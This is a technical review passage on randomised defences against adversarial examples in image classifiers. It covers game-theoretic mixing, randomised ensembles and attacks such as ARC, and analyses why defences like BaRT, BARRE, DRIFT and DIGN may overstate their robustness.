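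Defenders can reply that randomisation is meant to make attacks require this much computation. According to NVIDIA's account of BaRT, the team's attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of the company's DGX machines, while the defence added a few hundred milliseconds per image. NVIDIA compares this with cryptography. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend raising the variance of the gradients. In a preliminary test, extra noise during purification improved robustness but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. They report that their strongest attack on 1,024 ImageNet photographs took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

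The comparison with cryptography is weak, though. Seven days on eight cards is about 80 minutes per image on one card, which is a burden for a researcher who needs a thousand images but not for an attacker who needs one. The computation required also grows slowly. Each doubling of the noise multiplies the number of draws by four, whereas a few extra bits in a cryptographic key can multiply the work of an exhaustive search a thousandfold. Noise also hurts the defender by lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and colleagues' momentum trick shows that a better search method can remove much of the attacker's computation at once.

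A more promising use of the finding is to strengthen the part of the defence that does not depend on the random draw. Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes as well as random noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1% under their usual attack and from 48.9% to 55.8% under the stronger one. Accuracy also improved when the attacker knew the draws, for the purifiers they tested that way, so at least part of the gain does not come from hiding the gradient.

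## Choosing one of several models at random

A defender can also leave the input alone and make the choice of model random. A randomised ensemble is a set of models f₁, …, f_M with probabilities α₁, …, α_M. For each input it draws one model according to these probabilities and returns that model's answer, so an ensemble of five models costs no more to run than one. A white-box attacker has to settle on the altered input before the draw. The attacker's best expected score on an input x with label y is

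max Σᵢ αᵢ · [fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the bracket equals 1 if model i gets the altered input wrong and 0 otherwise. The attacker thus looks for the one change that fools models with the largest total probability. Robust accuracy is one minus this score, averaged over inputs. With only a few models the attacker can compute the sum exactly, so there is no sampling noise to average away. If a randomised ensemble is hard to attack, it has to be because its models disagree about which changes fool them.

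### The game-theoretic case for mixing

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for altering an input. This penalty represents limited queries or the risk of detection. They prove that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. Every classifier has a best attack, but some other classifier does better against that attack and has a best attack of its own, so the cycle never ends. On this account, *adversarial training* keeps training the classifier against an attack that stops being the best one as soon as the classifier can resist it.

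The usual answer to such a cycle in game theory is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random. Pinot and colleagues take any classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and let h₂ be the best classifier against that attack. They prove that using h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise gives a lower risk than h₁ alone, as long as α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ. The result depends on the penalty λ that the attacker incurs for changing an input. Because h₂ is used with probability below λ, an attack that fools only h₂ gains less than the penalty. An attack that fools only h₁ is still worthwhile, but it now works only a fraction α of the time. Ordinary robustness tests don't penalise the attacker, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

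Their toy example shows the trade-off by counting the points on which an attacker can fool the classifier. The original classifier has eight. Adversarial training moves the boundary, preventing five of these attacks but creating four new ones, for a total of seven. Choosing at random with equal probability between the original classifier and its best response leaves two of the old attacks always working, makes the other six work half the time, and adds three new ones that also work half the time. The expected total is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

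*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later proved that the game always has approximate equilibria when both sides may randomise. This is a reason to consider randomised classifiers, but the proof doesn't provide a method for building a good one.

Pinot and colleagues built their mixture of two models with boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one model adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. They used the second model for 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under an adapted version of PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

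### When two models are better than one

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each model err. Every input then belongs to one of five groups:

| What the attacker can do on the input | Share of inputs | Best expected score |
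|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but never both with one change | p | the larger of α₁ and α₂ |
| Fool both with one change | q | 1 |
| Fool only model 1 | r₁ | α₁ |
| Fool only model 2 | r₂ | α₂ |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

It follows that η₁ = p + q + r₁ and η₂ = p + q + r₂, and that the ensemble's risk is

p · max(α₁, α₂) + q + r₁α₁ + r₂α₂

Plotted against α₁, this is two straight lines that meet at α₁ = ½. Its lowest point must lie there or at one of the ends, where the defender uses a single model. At ½ the risk is

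½ (η₁ + η₂ − p)

which is lower than both η₁ and η₂ exactly when p > |η₁ − η₂|. If η₁ = η₂ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, mixing lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.4. If p = 0, the mixture is no better than either model, however different the two may look in other respects.

The same paper gives a limit for any number of models. If the models' individual risks, sorted from smallest to largest, are η₁, η₂, …, η_M, no choice of probabilities can bring the ensemble's risk below the smallest of η₁/1, η₂/2, …, η_M/M. For two models with a risk of 0.5 each, the limit is 0.25, and the ensemble reaches it only if no single change to an input fools both models.

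Mixing a strong model with a weak one seldom improves on the strong model alone. Suppose η₁ = 0.5 and η₂ = 0.9. Mixing helps only if p exceeds 0.4, but p can't be more than 0.5, because it counts only inputs on which model 1 can fail. So on more than 80% of the inputs where the strong model can fail, no change that fools it must also fool the weak one. This condition is hard to meet, since weak models fail under many different changes and adversarial examples often transfer between models. If η₂ is more than twice η₁, mixing can't help.

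*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any number of models, the ensemble's risk equals the average risk of its members minus a "matching penny gap". For one input, this gap is the total probability of the models that an attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of models that a single change to the input can fool at once. In the example with p = 0.2, the gap is ½ on a fifth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.1 and the ensemble's risk is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

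They also prove that in problems with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the randomised ensemble. To see why, let P(x) be the probability that the ensemble answers "cat", and consider the deterministic classifiers that answer "cat" whenever P(x) is above a fixed threshold. The ensemble's risk is the average of their risks over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so at least one of them is no worse than the average. But such a classifier has to run every model on every input, while the randomised ensemble runs only one. The argument also fails when there are more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that randomisation can play a crucial role in that case.

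All these results assume the attacker gets a single attempt. Against an attacker who can keep retrying, the ensemble eventually fails on a share p + q + r₁ + r₂ of inputs. This share is never smaller than η₁ or η₂, so the defender then does best to use the more robust model alone.

### How a hard search can pass for robustness

The theorem assumes an attacker who always finds the best change. A real attacker can't apply gradient descent to a count of fooled models, because the count is flat almost everywhere. The usual substitute is averaged PGD, an adaptive attack that follows the gradient of the models' average loss, but it can fail badly.

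In a simple example, two linear models classify a point in the plane. Each is used half the time, and both are correct at the starting point. The attacker may move the point by a distance of up to ε = 1 in any direction. Each model's boundary is 0.8 away, one in a direction 60° above the horizontal axis and the other 60° below it. Neither model alone is robust, since a step of length 1 directly towards its boundary crosses it. Crossing both boundaries at once would require moving the point at least 1.6 along the axis, which exceeds ε. The attacker can therefore fool either model but not both, so the ensemble's true robust accuracy on this input is 50%.

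Averaged PGD adds the two gradients. Their vertical parts cancel, and the attack goes along the axis. A step of length 1 in that direction gets only cos 60° = 0.5 closer to each boundary, so it fools neither model. The logistic losses are:

| Step of length 1 | Loss of model 1 | Loss of model 2 | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0% |
| Straight at model 1 | 0.798 | 0.241 | 0.520 | 50% |

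PGD has found the true maximum of the average loss, but that maximum is useless as an attack, so more steps or restarts won't help. An evaluator would report 100% robust accuracy on this input instead of the real 50%, because the attack optimised the wrong quantity. The gradients are exact, but the effect is the same as with other gradient masking.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that against linear models, each step of averaged PGD is equivalent to a step of ordinary PGD against a single linear classifier that may not be in the ensemble. In the extreme case, an ensemble has two models whose opposite gradients sum to zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. Training that makes models' gradients point in different directions can therefore raise the measured robustness of a randomised ensemble without removing any adversarial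 examples.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average of several models "may be arbitrarily ineffective". It also proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear models, when the number of models grows with the dimension of the data. This gives defenders little computational protection in practice, because real ensembles are small. With two models there are only three combinations to try to fool, and with eight there are 255. The attacker also needs only a good attack, not the best possible one.

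### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that aims at real members of the ensemble and keeps track of how many it has fooled. They call it ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. Against linear models it works as follows:

1. Sort the models by probability, most likely first, and start with no change to the input.
2. Take the next model and compute the direction and distance to its boundary.
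3. Add a step in that direction to the current change, then rescale the sum to length ε. If the boundary is within reach, make the step large enough that the rescaled change still fools this model.
4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy under the new change. Keep the change if accuracy has not gone up, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every model has had a turn.

In the example above, ARC first targets model 1 and halves the expected accuracy. It then targets model 2 and fools it, but no longer fools model 1, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%, which is the correct answer.

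The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so ARC goes through the models many times in small steps. At each step it treats each network as linear near the current input, estimates from the gradients which wrong class has the nearest boundary, and moves the input towards it. For data with 100 classes, checking only four candidate classes made the attack over 14 times faster without noticeably weakening it. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the models are linear and all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a change that makes at least one of them misclassify it whenever such a change exists. They have no such guarantee for neural networks, and even in the linear case ARC may miss the best change.

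They then rebuilt the defence of Pinot and colleagues on several datasets and networks. The limit was ε = 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Data and network | Single adversarially trained model, PGD | Ensemble of two, averaged PGD | Same ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
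| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every case the apparent gain turned into a loss. The table compares the single model and the ensemble under different attacks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC on the ResNet-20 ensemble at a range of mixing probabilities and found that accuracy was highest when the defender never used the second model.

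The ResNet-20 ensemble kept 61.1% accuracy against averaged PGD without restarts and slightly more, 63.0%, with ten random restarts. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they only found changes to the input with a higher average loss, which can be less effective attacks, as in the linear example.

Simple arithmetic shows that the 61.1% accuracy is too high, without any new attack. The ensemble used its first model, the adversarially trained one, for about 90% of inputs, and plain PGD fools that model on 54.3% of inputs. An attacker who ignores the second model and reuses those examples succeeds at least 0.9 × 54.3% ≈ 49% of the time, which leaves at most 51% accuracy. The 90% is also suspicious, because according to the two-model theorem, the only probabilities that can be uniquely best are one half each or a single model all the time. A search that settles on 90 to 10 probably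 does so because its attack is weak.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble of three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives models different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the examples made against the others, but failed on those made against itself. When each network was used a third of the time, accuracy was 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

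If no change could fool two of the networks at once, an attacker would succeed at most a third of the time on inputs that all three normally get right. ARC succeeded 85% of the time, so its changes fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. The networks had many adversarial examples in common, but attacks on one network at a time had rarely found them. Low transfer between models is therefore weak evidence for a large p, because the usual transfer test doesn't look for changes that fool both models.

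*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) compared ARC with averaged PGD on pairs of linear models, varying the angle between the models from 0° to 180°, and found that neither attack was better at every angle. Because ARC deals with one model at a time, it can miss a small region in which both models fail.

The two-model example shows this if the boundaries are 0.45 away instead of 0.8. A step along the axis still moves 0.5 towards each boundary, which is now enough to cross both, so averaged PGD succeeds every time. ARC first crosses model 1's boundary. It then adds a large step towards model 2, which undoes the progress against model 1, so it fools only one model. The robust accuracy measured with ARC is therefore 50%, when the true figure is zero.

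Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' lattice climber attack searches through sets of models, moving from changes that fool one model to changes that fool several. It has stronger guarantees than ARC for linear models with two classes, and in their experiments it was better at fooling several models at once. Until a single attack works best in every case, it is sensible to run all of these attacks, along with plain attacks on each individual model, and keep the best result for each input.

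### Training models to be mixed

None of this rules out a randomised ensemble that works. Dbouk and Shanbhag used their 2023 theorem to design BARRE, a training method meant to keep each model's risk low while increasing the share of inputs on which no single change fools all the models. BAT did not keep each model's risk low, since an attacker could fool its second model on every input.

BARRE first trains one model with ordinary adversarial training. Each further model starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole current ensemble, including itself. BARRE also periodically adjusts the probability of choosing each model by attacking the ensemble, counting how often each model fails, and shifting probability away from those that fail most. The ensemble's risk is a convex function of these probabilities, so the procedure converges to the best ones if the attack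 is optimal. Weaknesses in the attack make the resulting probabilities less reliable.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC at ε = 8/255. The middle column gives a simple baseline, in which the defender adversarially trains several models from different random starting points and mixes them.

| Network | One model | Independently trained models, mixed | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 models) | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
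| MobileNetV1 (5 models) | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 (4 models) | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

The gains are believable but small, and most of them come from mixing itself, not from BARRE's training. They are also far from the theoretical limit. If each of the five independent ResNet-20s has about the same risk as the single one, 58%, the mixture's risk could in theory be as low as 58/5, or about 12%, but the measured risk is 54%. The matching penny gap is therefore only about four percentage points, so the models still share nearly all of their adversarial examples.

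Even these gains may be overestimates. ARC is weakest at fooling several models at once, which can make an ensemble look more robust than it is but doesn't affect the result for the single model it is compared with. Dbouk and Shanbhag used a version of ARC improved for ensembles whose models are chosen with equal probability, but they could not test against the lattice climber, which came two years later.

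The better argument for BARRE is that it needs less computation. A deterministic ensemble of four ResNet-20s, trained with a method called MRBoost, reached 46.3% by running all four and combining their outputs, which took 324 million operations per image. BARRE's four models reached 46.4% with 81 million. The defender still has to store all four models, so BARRE doesn't save memory.

### Switching parts of a single network

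Other designs save memory by randomising only part of a network. *Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces a group of layers with several parallel versions and sends each input through one of them at random. The versions come from networks trained from different starting points, so their gradients differ, but they share the remaining layers. *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) randomly picks one of several types of normalisation layer, which rescale the signals inside a network. *Double-Win Quant* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) runs the same network at a randomly chosen numerical precision, on the grounds that attacks made at one precision transfer poorly to another.

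Each of these is a randomised ensemble whose members share most of their weights, so the same theory applies. If 20 layers each have four types of normalisation to choose from, the ensemble has 4²⁰ members, or about a trillion possible paths through the network. But the risk depends on the share of paths that one change to the input can fool, not directly on their number. Because the paths share so many weights, they may well share most of their adversarial examples too. An attacker can't attack every path in turn, as ARC would, but can sample some, attack them together, and check the result on fresh ones. The DVERGE result is a reason not to take low transfer between settings as proof that this attack will fail.

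### Mixing existing defences

If similar models share most of their weaknesses, a defender might do better with models that have little in common. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) mixes ready-made defences without training them further. Its CIFAR-10 set has eight defences, including two versions of BaRT (described earlier), adversarially trained networks of different designs, spiking networks (which pass signals as discrete pulses), and a wide ResNet adversarially trained with extra images from a diffusion model.

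They first measured how often adversarial examples made against one model also fooled another. Two adversarially trained models correctly classified over 99% of the examples made against BaRT with one transformation. Examples transferred much more often between related defences. BaRT with one transformation correctly classified only 18.6% of the examples made against BaRT with ten.

They then set up a finite game in which the defender chooses a group of defences, which vote on each input, and the attacker chooses from a fixed list of attacks. A table records the accuracy of every group under every attack. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the probabilities of choosing each group that give the defender the best guaranteed accuracy. The CIFAR-10 list has 64 attacks, of which eight target single defences and 56 target pairs. The attacks on pairs use two new methods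 that blend the gradients of several models and average over random draws where a defence needs it.

The best version also abstains when no class wins the vote outright, and an abstention counts as a failed attack. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88%, compared with 70% for the best single defence, the wide ResNet. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 7.2 points lower.

That comparison favours the defender, because the attacker has to draw an attack from the fixed list without looking at the image. Up to eight models may vote, but no attack on the list targets more than two, whereas a white-box attacker would target the whole group.

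Mahmood and colleagues ran a harder test in which the attacker knows the probabilities and picks the most effective ready-made example for each image. They score each result as the mean of ordinary and robust accuracy. The mixture's score fell from 88.6% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 56.6% to 46.8% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Choosing the probabilities carefully helped, since the best CIFAR-10 ensemble with equal probabilities scored only 57.6% in the same test. But the wide ResNet on its own had scored 83.2% and 47.3% under the strongest individual attack they ran on it. They didn't run the harder test on single defences, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, and whether the mixture is more robust than its best member remains open.

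## Gradients that the components share

When a defence picks a transformation or model at random, the attacker needs a single change to the input that works against many of the components. A gradient attack finds such a change faster when the components' gradients are more closely aligned, so some defenders train the components to have less aligned gradients.

### What disagreement costs the attacker

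Gradient alignment is the cosine between the input gradients of two components. Suppose the attacker moves the input by a small step δ along g₁, the gradient of component 1. To a first approximation, the loss of component 2 changes by

⟨g₂, δ⟩ = ‖g₂‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos(g₁, g₂)

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A step aimed directly at component 2 would have raised its loss by ‖g₂‖ · ‖δ‖, so the cosine is the share of that progress that carries over. This is why attacks tend to transfer between models with aligned gradients.

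An attacker who faces the whole defence would follow the average gradient instead. Take M components whose gradients u₁, …, u_M all have length 1, with the same cosine ρ between every pair, and let s be their sum. Each gradient contributes 1 to the squared length of s and each of the M(M−1) ordered pairs contributes ρ, so

‖s‖² = M + M(M−1)ρ

The inner product of any one gradient with s is 1 + (M−1)ρ. A step of length 1 along s therefore advances each component by

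(1 + (M−1)ρ) / ‖s‖ = √((1 + (M−1)ρ) / M)

of what a dedicated step would. No other direction does better for the component that gains least.

| Cosine between each pair | 2 components | 4 components | 10 components | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| −1/(M−1), the lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

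Unrelated gradients slow the attacker by a factor of √M, but the gradients must oppose one another to stop this step. Many components can't all be strongly opposed to one another, because the squared length of s can't be negative. With ten components, the lowest cosine that every pair can share is −1/9.

If the losses were exactly linear, the slowdown would be hardness of the first kind, because fooling every component would take a change √M times as large as fooling one. This helps only if the components are already fairly robust. If a change of one eighth of the limit is enough to fool each of ten unrelated components separately, a change of about 0.4 times the limit fools all ten together. The attacker also doesn't have to fool all ten. If the defence chooses a component at random, a step aimed at four of them is half as effective against each as a step aimed at that component alone, but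 it can still succeed 40% of the time.

The calculation also measures steps by Euclidean length, whereas the usual limit applies to each pixel separately. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but an attacker who moves both pixels by ε gains as much on each component as with a step aimed at that component alone. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a cosine of 0, but the best joint step gains only half as much on each component as a step aimed at it alone.

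A more serious limitation is that real losses are curved, so the gradients change direction as the input moves. PGD recomputes the gradients at every step, so a cosine measured at the original image describes little more than the first step. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* found that transfer also depends on how flat the loss is around the altered input and how close that input is to each model's local optimum, neither of which the cosine measures.

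### Early training methods

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a gradient alignment loss (GAL) to ordinary training. It penalises a set of models for having similar input gradients, to shrink the range of input changes that fool them all. They designed it to defend against attackers who build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the target. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposed a similar measure, a gradient diversity rating, that can also serve as a training target. DVERGE, from the same year, works less directly, by training each model on adversarial examples made against the others.

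*TRS* (2021) showed that gradients at right angles are not enough. One of its theorems bounds the probability that a change of Euclidean length ε, made against model F, pushes both F and a second model G to the same chosen wrong label:

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1+S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, ℓ is the smallest loss either model gives the wrong label before the attack, and B is the maximum gradient length. S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input. The square root is the formula above applied to two components. The last term contains β, which limits how fast a gradient can change as the input changes. A model with a small β is called smooth.

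The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. Lowering the cosine S from 1 to 0 reduces the middle term only from 2εB to about 1.7εB, whereas a large β makes the bound useless whatever the value of S. Two models' boundaries can lie very close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

*TRS* therefore trains with two penalties. One is on the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients, because minimising the signed cosine would give the models opposite gradients and make them contradict each other. The other is on the largest gradients that PGD can find near each training image, which encourages smoothness. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone had 56.1% accuracy under a single-step attack at ε = 0.02, but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD at half that ε, so the disagreement between its gradients apparently hindered little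 beyond the first step. An ensemble trained with both penalties had 50.5% accuracy under the same PGD attack.

These ensembles average the answers of all their models instead of drawing one. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found in *MORA* that diverging gradients can mislead an attack on the combined loss here too, so that it may fool most of the models while the ensemble still answers correctly. Their attack weights each model by how much a change in its answer would shift the ensemble's, and stops targeting models it has already fooled. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit.

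| Defence | Number of models | PGD | Reweighting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 3 | 8.13% | 0.51% |
| GAL | 8 | 53.39% | 27.44% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 44.49% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.13% | 55.57% |
| TRS | 3 | 14.01% | 7.60% |
| TRS | 8 | 18.02% | 15.64% |

About half of the apparent robustness of the eight GAL models came from a poor search. Eight DVERGE models kept nearly all of theirs, possibly because DVERGE trains on adversarial examples, while GAL only changes gradients. Even so, most of the defences Yu and colleagues tested had almost no accuracy left at ε = 0.02, and the ARC attack had similar success against a defence that chose randomly among three DVERGE models. The TRS results are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues had to retrain those models from the official code, and their versions were much weaker under PGD than the original paper reports.

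When DVERGE was combined with adversarial training and tested at ε = 0.03, an ensemble of three models had 42.65% accuracy and an ensemble of eight had 39.35%, so adding diverse models made the defence slightly worse.

### DRIFT: training filters to disagree

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, applied the idea to random transformations. They argue that BaRT and similar defences fail because their transformations leave the gradients too similar, a property they call gradient consensus. But BaRT's designers had reported nearly perpendicular gradients at successive attack steps, and a better attack still defeated BaRT.

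DRIFT puts four small filters in front of a frozen image classifier and draws one at random each time the model runs. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image through two layers of convolutions. The filters are trained on a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_CE + 0.5 · L_JS + 0.5 · L_LVJP + L_adv

- L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over the filters, and keeps predictions on unaltered images correct.
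- L_JS compares how two filters pass gradients back to the image. It takes a random vector v, multiplies it by the transposed matrix of derivatives of each filter, and penalises the squared cosine between the two results.
- L_LVJP does the same for the filter and classifier together, starting from a random mixture of class scores. It also compares each filter with the unfiltered classifier.
- L_adv uses PGD examples made against the unfiltered classifier and penalises the filter that handles them worst.

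The two separation losses square the cosine, so they push gradients towards right angles rather than opposite directions. The theory behind them is narrower than the claim, because the main theorem only bounds the success of a change "crafted on a single filter" against the other filters. It doesn't cover a white-box attacker who optimises against all four, for whom the √M calculation gives a factor of two at best.

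The measured gain is much larger. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a ResNet-v2 classifier had 3.70% accuracy under PGD with EOT when the filters were trained without the separation losses. With the full method it had 53.78%, compared with 84.66% on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack with EOT, the full method had 50.12% accuracy with this classifier and between 47.97% and 54.90% with the other three. Guesmi and Shafique emphasise a higher figure of 60.19%, but it comes from an attack that also uses BPDA, replacing the filters' gradients with the identity. This only weakens the attack, because the filters are differentiable.

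These attacks averaged over five random draws per step. More draws made a large difference for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

| Limit ε | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Sampling is an odd way to attack four filters, because five draws include all four only 23% of the time if each is equally likely. An attacker could get the exact average with less work by computing one gradient through each filter, but the reported attacks don't do this. As a rough check, suppose right angles between the gradients double the change an attacker needs. DRIFT's accuracy at 8/255 should then be about 8.47%, which is this classifier's accuracy at 4/255 without the separation losses. DRIFT's measured accuracy was still falling towards that figure at 20 draws.

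A simpler attack on DRIFT may already be stronger than the adaptive attacks Guesmi and Shafique tested. On Inception-v3, they report that examples made against the first filter left the other three with 58.83%, 47.17% and 43.67% accuracy, but they leave out the first filter's own accuracy. If PGD fooled that filter every time, average accuracy across the four filters would be 37.4%, well below the 49.66% under their strongest adaptive attack. Even if the first filter still classified 40% of the images correctly, the average would be 47.4%. This is the same weakness that averaged PGD has against randomised ensembles, so ARC and the lattice climber, which Guesmi and Shafique did not use, are obvious attacks to try on DRIFT.

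On gradient masking, the DRIFT paper argues that the defence makes gradients diverge instead of disappear, and that every part of it is differentiable. As evidence, it reports that the gradients have a normal length (a median of 1.67), that predicted slopes match measured changes in the loss to within a median of 0.005 to 0.008, and that the loss surface looks smooth.

The slope test is weaker than it sounds because Guesmi and Shafique measured slopes in random directions. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction, so the mismatch is as large as the slope being checked. The picture of the loss surface covers random steps hundreds of times shorter than the changes an attacker may make at ε = 4/255. Even exact, smooth gradients can mislead an attack, as they did with the two linear models in the previous section.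 Attacks that use no gradients would be a better check, but Guesmi and Shafique report those only for an attacker who doesn't know about the filters.

### DIGN: disagreement as a by-product

In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) obtained far stronger disagreement without aiming for it. They freeze an adversarially trained network and insert a tiny neural network before every activation function. These adapters reshape the signal in each channel and add about 6% to the number of weights. At test time, the defence adds Gaussian noise to the image (standard deviation 0.1 on CIFAR-10), smooths the result with 50 passes of an edge-preserving filter, and bases its prediction on this single noisy version.

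Only the adapters learn. For each training image, an attack with ten PGD steps and four noise draws per step finds an altered image x′, and the adapters then minimise

−log p(y | x, noise) + 5 · KL( p(· | x, noise) ‖ p(· | x′, new noise) )

The first term rewards the correct label on a noisy but unattacked image. The second measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is attacked and the noise is redrawn. Neither term includes the angle between gradients.

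Ye and colleagues measured that angle before adding the filter. They took 100 images, drew noise 32 times for each, and compared every pair of gradients. The average cosine was 0.00095 for DIGN, compared with 0.43 for the original network with noise and 0.51 for a network trained with noise and adapters from scratch. As the number of draws grows, the formula for an average step approaches √ρ. One step along the true average gradient is therefore roughly 3% as effective as a step made for a known draw for DIGN, and roughly 66% as effective for the original network with noise.

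The accuracy figures are striking too:

| Data (WRN-28-4 network) | Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original robust network | 82.19% | 50.26% | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | DIGN | 82.31% | 79.57% | 76.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original robust network | 56.71% | 27.77% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | DIGN | 52.72% | 50.64% | 46.16% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Original robust network | 47.60% | 20.70% | 15.43% |
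| Tiny ImageNet | DIGN | 42.30% | 41.20% | 35.47% |

The reported result would mean that a network with about six million weights matches the best deterministic model on RobustBench. But the attacks averaged over at most 30 draws per step, which is few for gradients this noisy. If all the gradients have about the same length, a cosine of 0.00095 means that their variance is about 1,050 times the squared length of the true average. The attacker would need about 1,050 draws to reduce the error to the size of the true average. With 20 draws, the estimated average has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true one.

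An attack also averages gradients across its steps, and AutoAttack took 100 steps in each of its two parts, so the difference in averaging is smaller than the difference between 20 and 1,050 draws. Still, the unfiltered defence's accuracy kept falling as the number of draws rose, from 74.90% with 5 to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. An attack with 20 steps of 1,050 draws would need 21,000 gradients per image. A forward pass takes 1.4 milliseconds, so even if a gradient takes several times as long, the attack would take a minute or two per image on one graphics card.

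With the smoothing filter, accuracy fell only from 80.49% with 5 draws to 79.67% with 30, which Ye and colleagues read as greater stability. However, they chose the filter's settings from 44 candidates by measuring accuracy under PGD with 20 draws. This favours any setting that blocks that attack, whether it removes adversarial examples or only degrades the gradient during backpropagation through 50 passes.

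Another result suggests that the attack's search was failing. Ye and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the change. It reduced the original network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 47.60% to 36.54%, while DIGN's accuracy was 42.30% without the attack and 42.32% under it. An attack that does not lower accuracy on 9,000 images is more likely to have found no useful direction than to have met a perfectly robust defence, though such a defence is possible in principle.

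### Robust defences tend to share weaknesses

DRIFT and DIGN try to separate the gradients, but other kinds of robust training may make them more similar. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) tested this on adversarially trained classifiers and on purifiers ranging from simple blurs to diffusion models.

The study compares adversarial sensitivity maps instead of using the plain cosine. For a classifier, the map records only whether the gradient at each pixel and colour channel is positive, negative or close to zero. Many purifiers have no usable gradient, so for these the researchers add random noise to the image and observe how the output changes. They mark a location +1 if its output value still varies with the noise, −1 if it always shifts the same way, and 0 if it hardly moves. The similarity of two defences is the cosine between their maps, averaged over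 100 images.

Maps of adversarially trained classifiers were consistently similar, even between different network designs, and concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image, while maps of undefended classifiers had almost nothing in common. Maps of purifiers were also similar for every pair, but these maps show only where a defence responds, not which change would cause an error. For example, two purifiers that leave every image unchanged would have identical maps without sharing any particular adversarial example.

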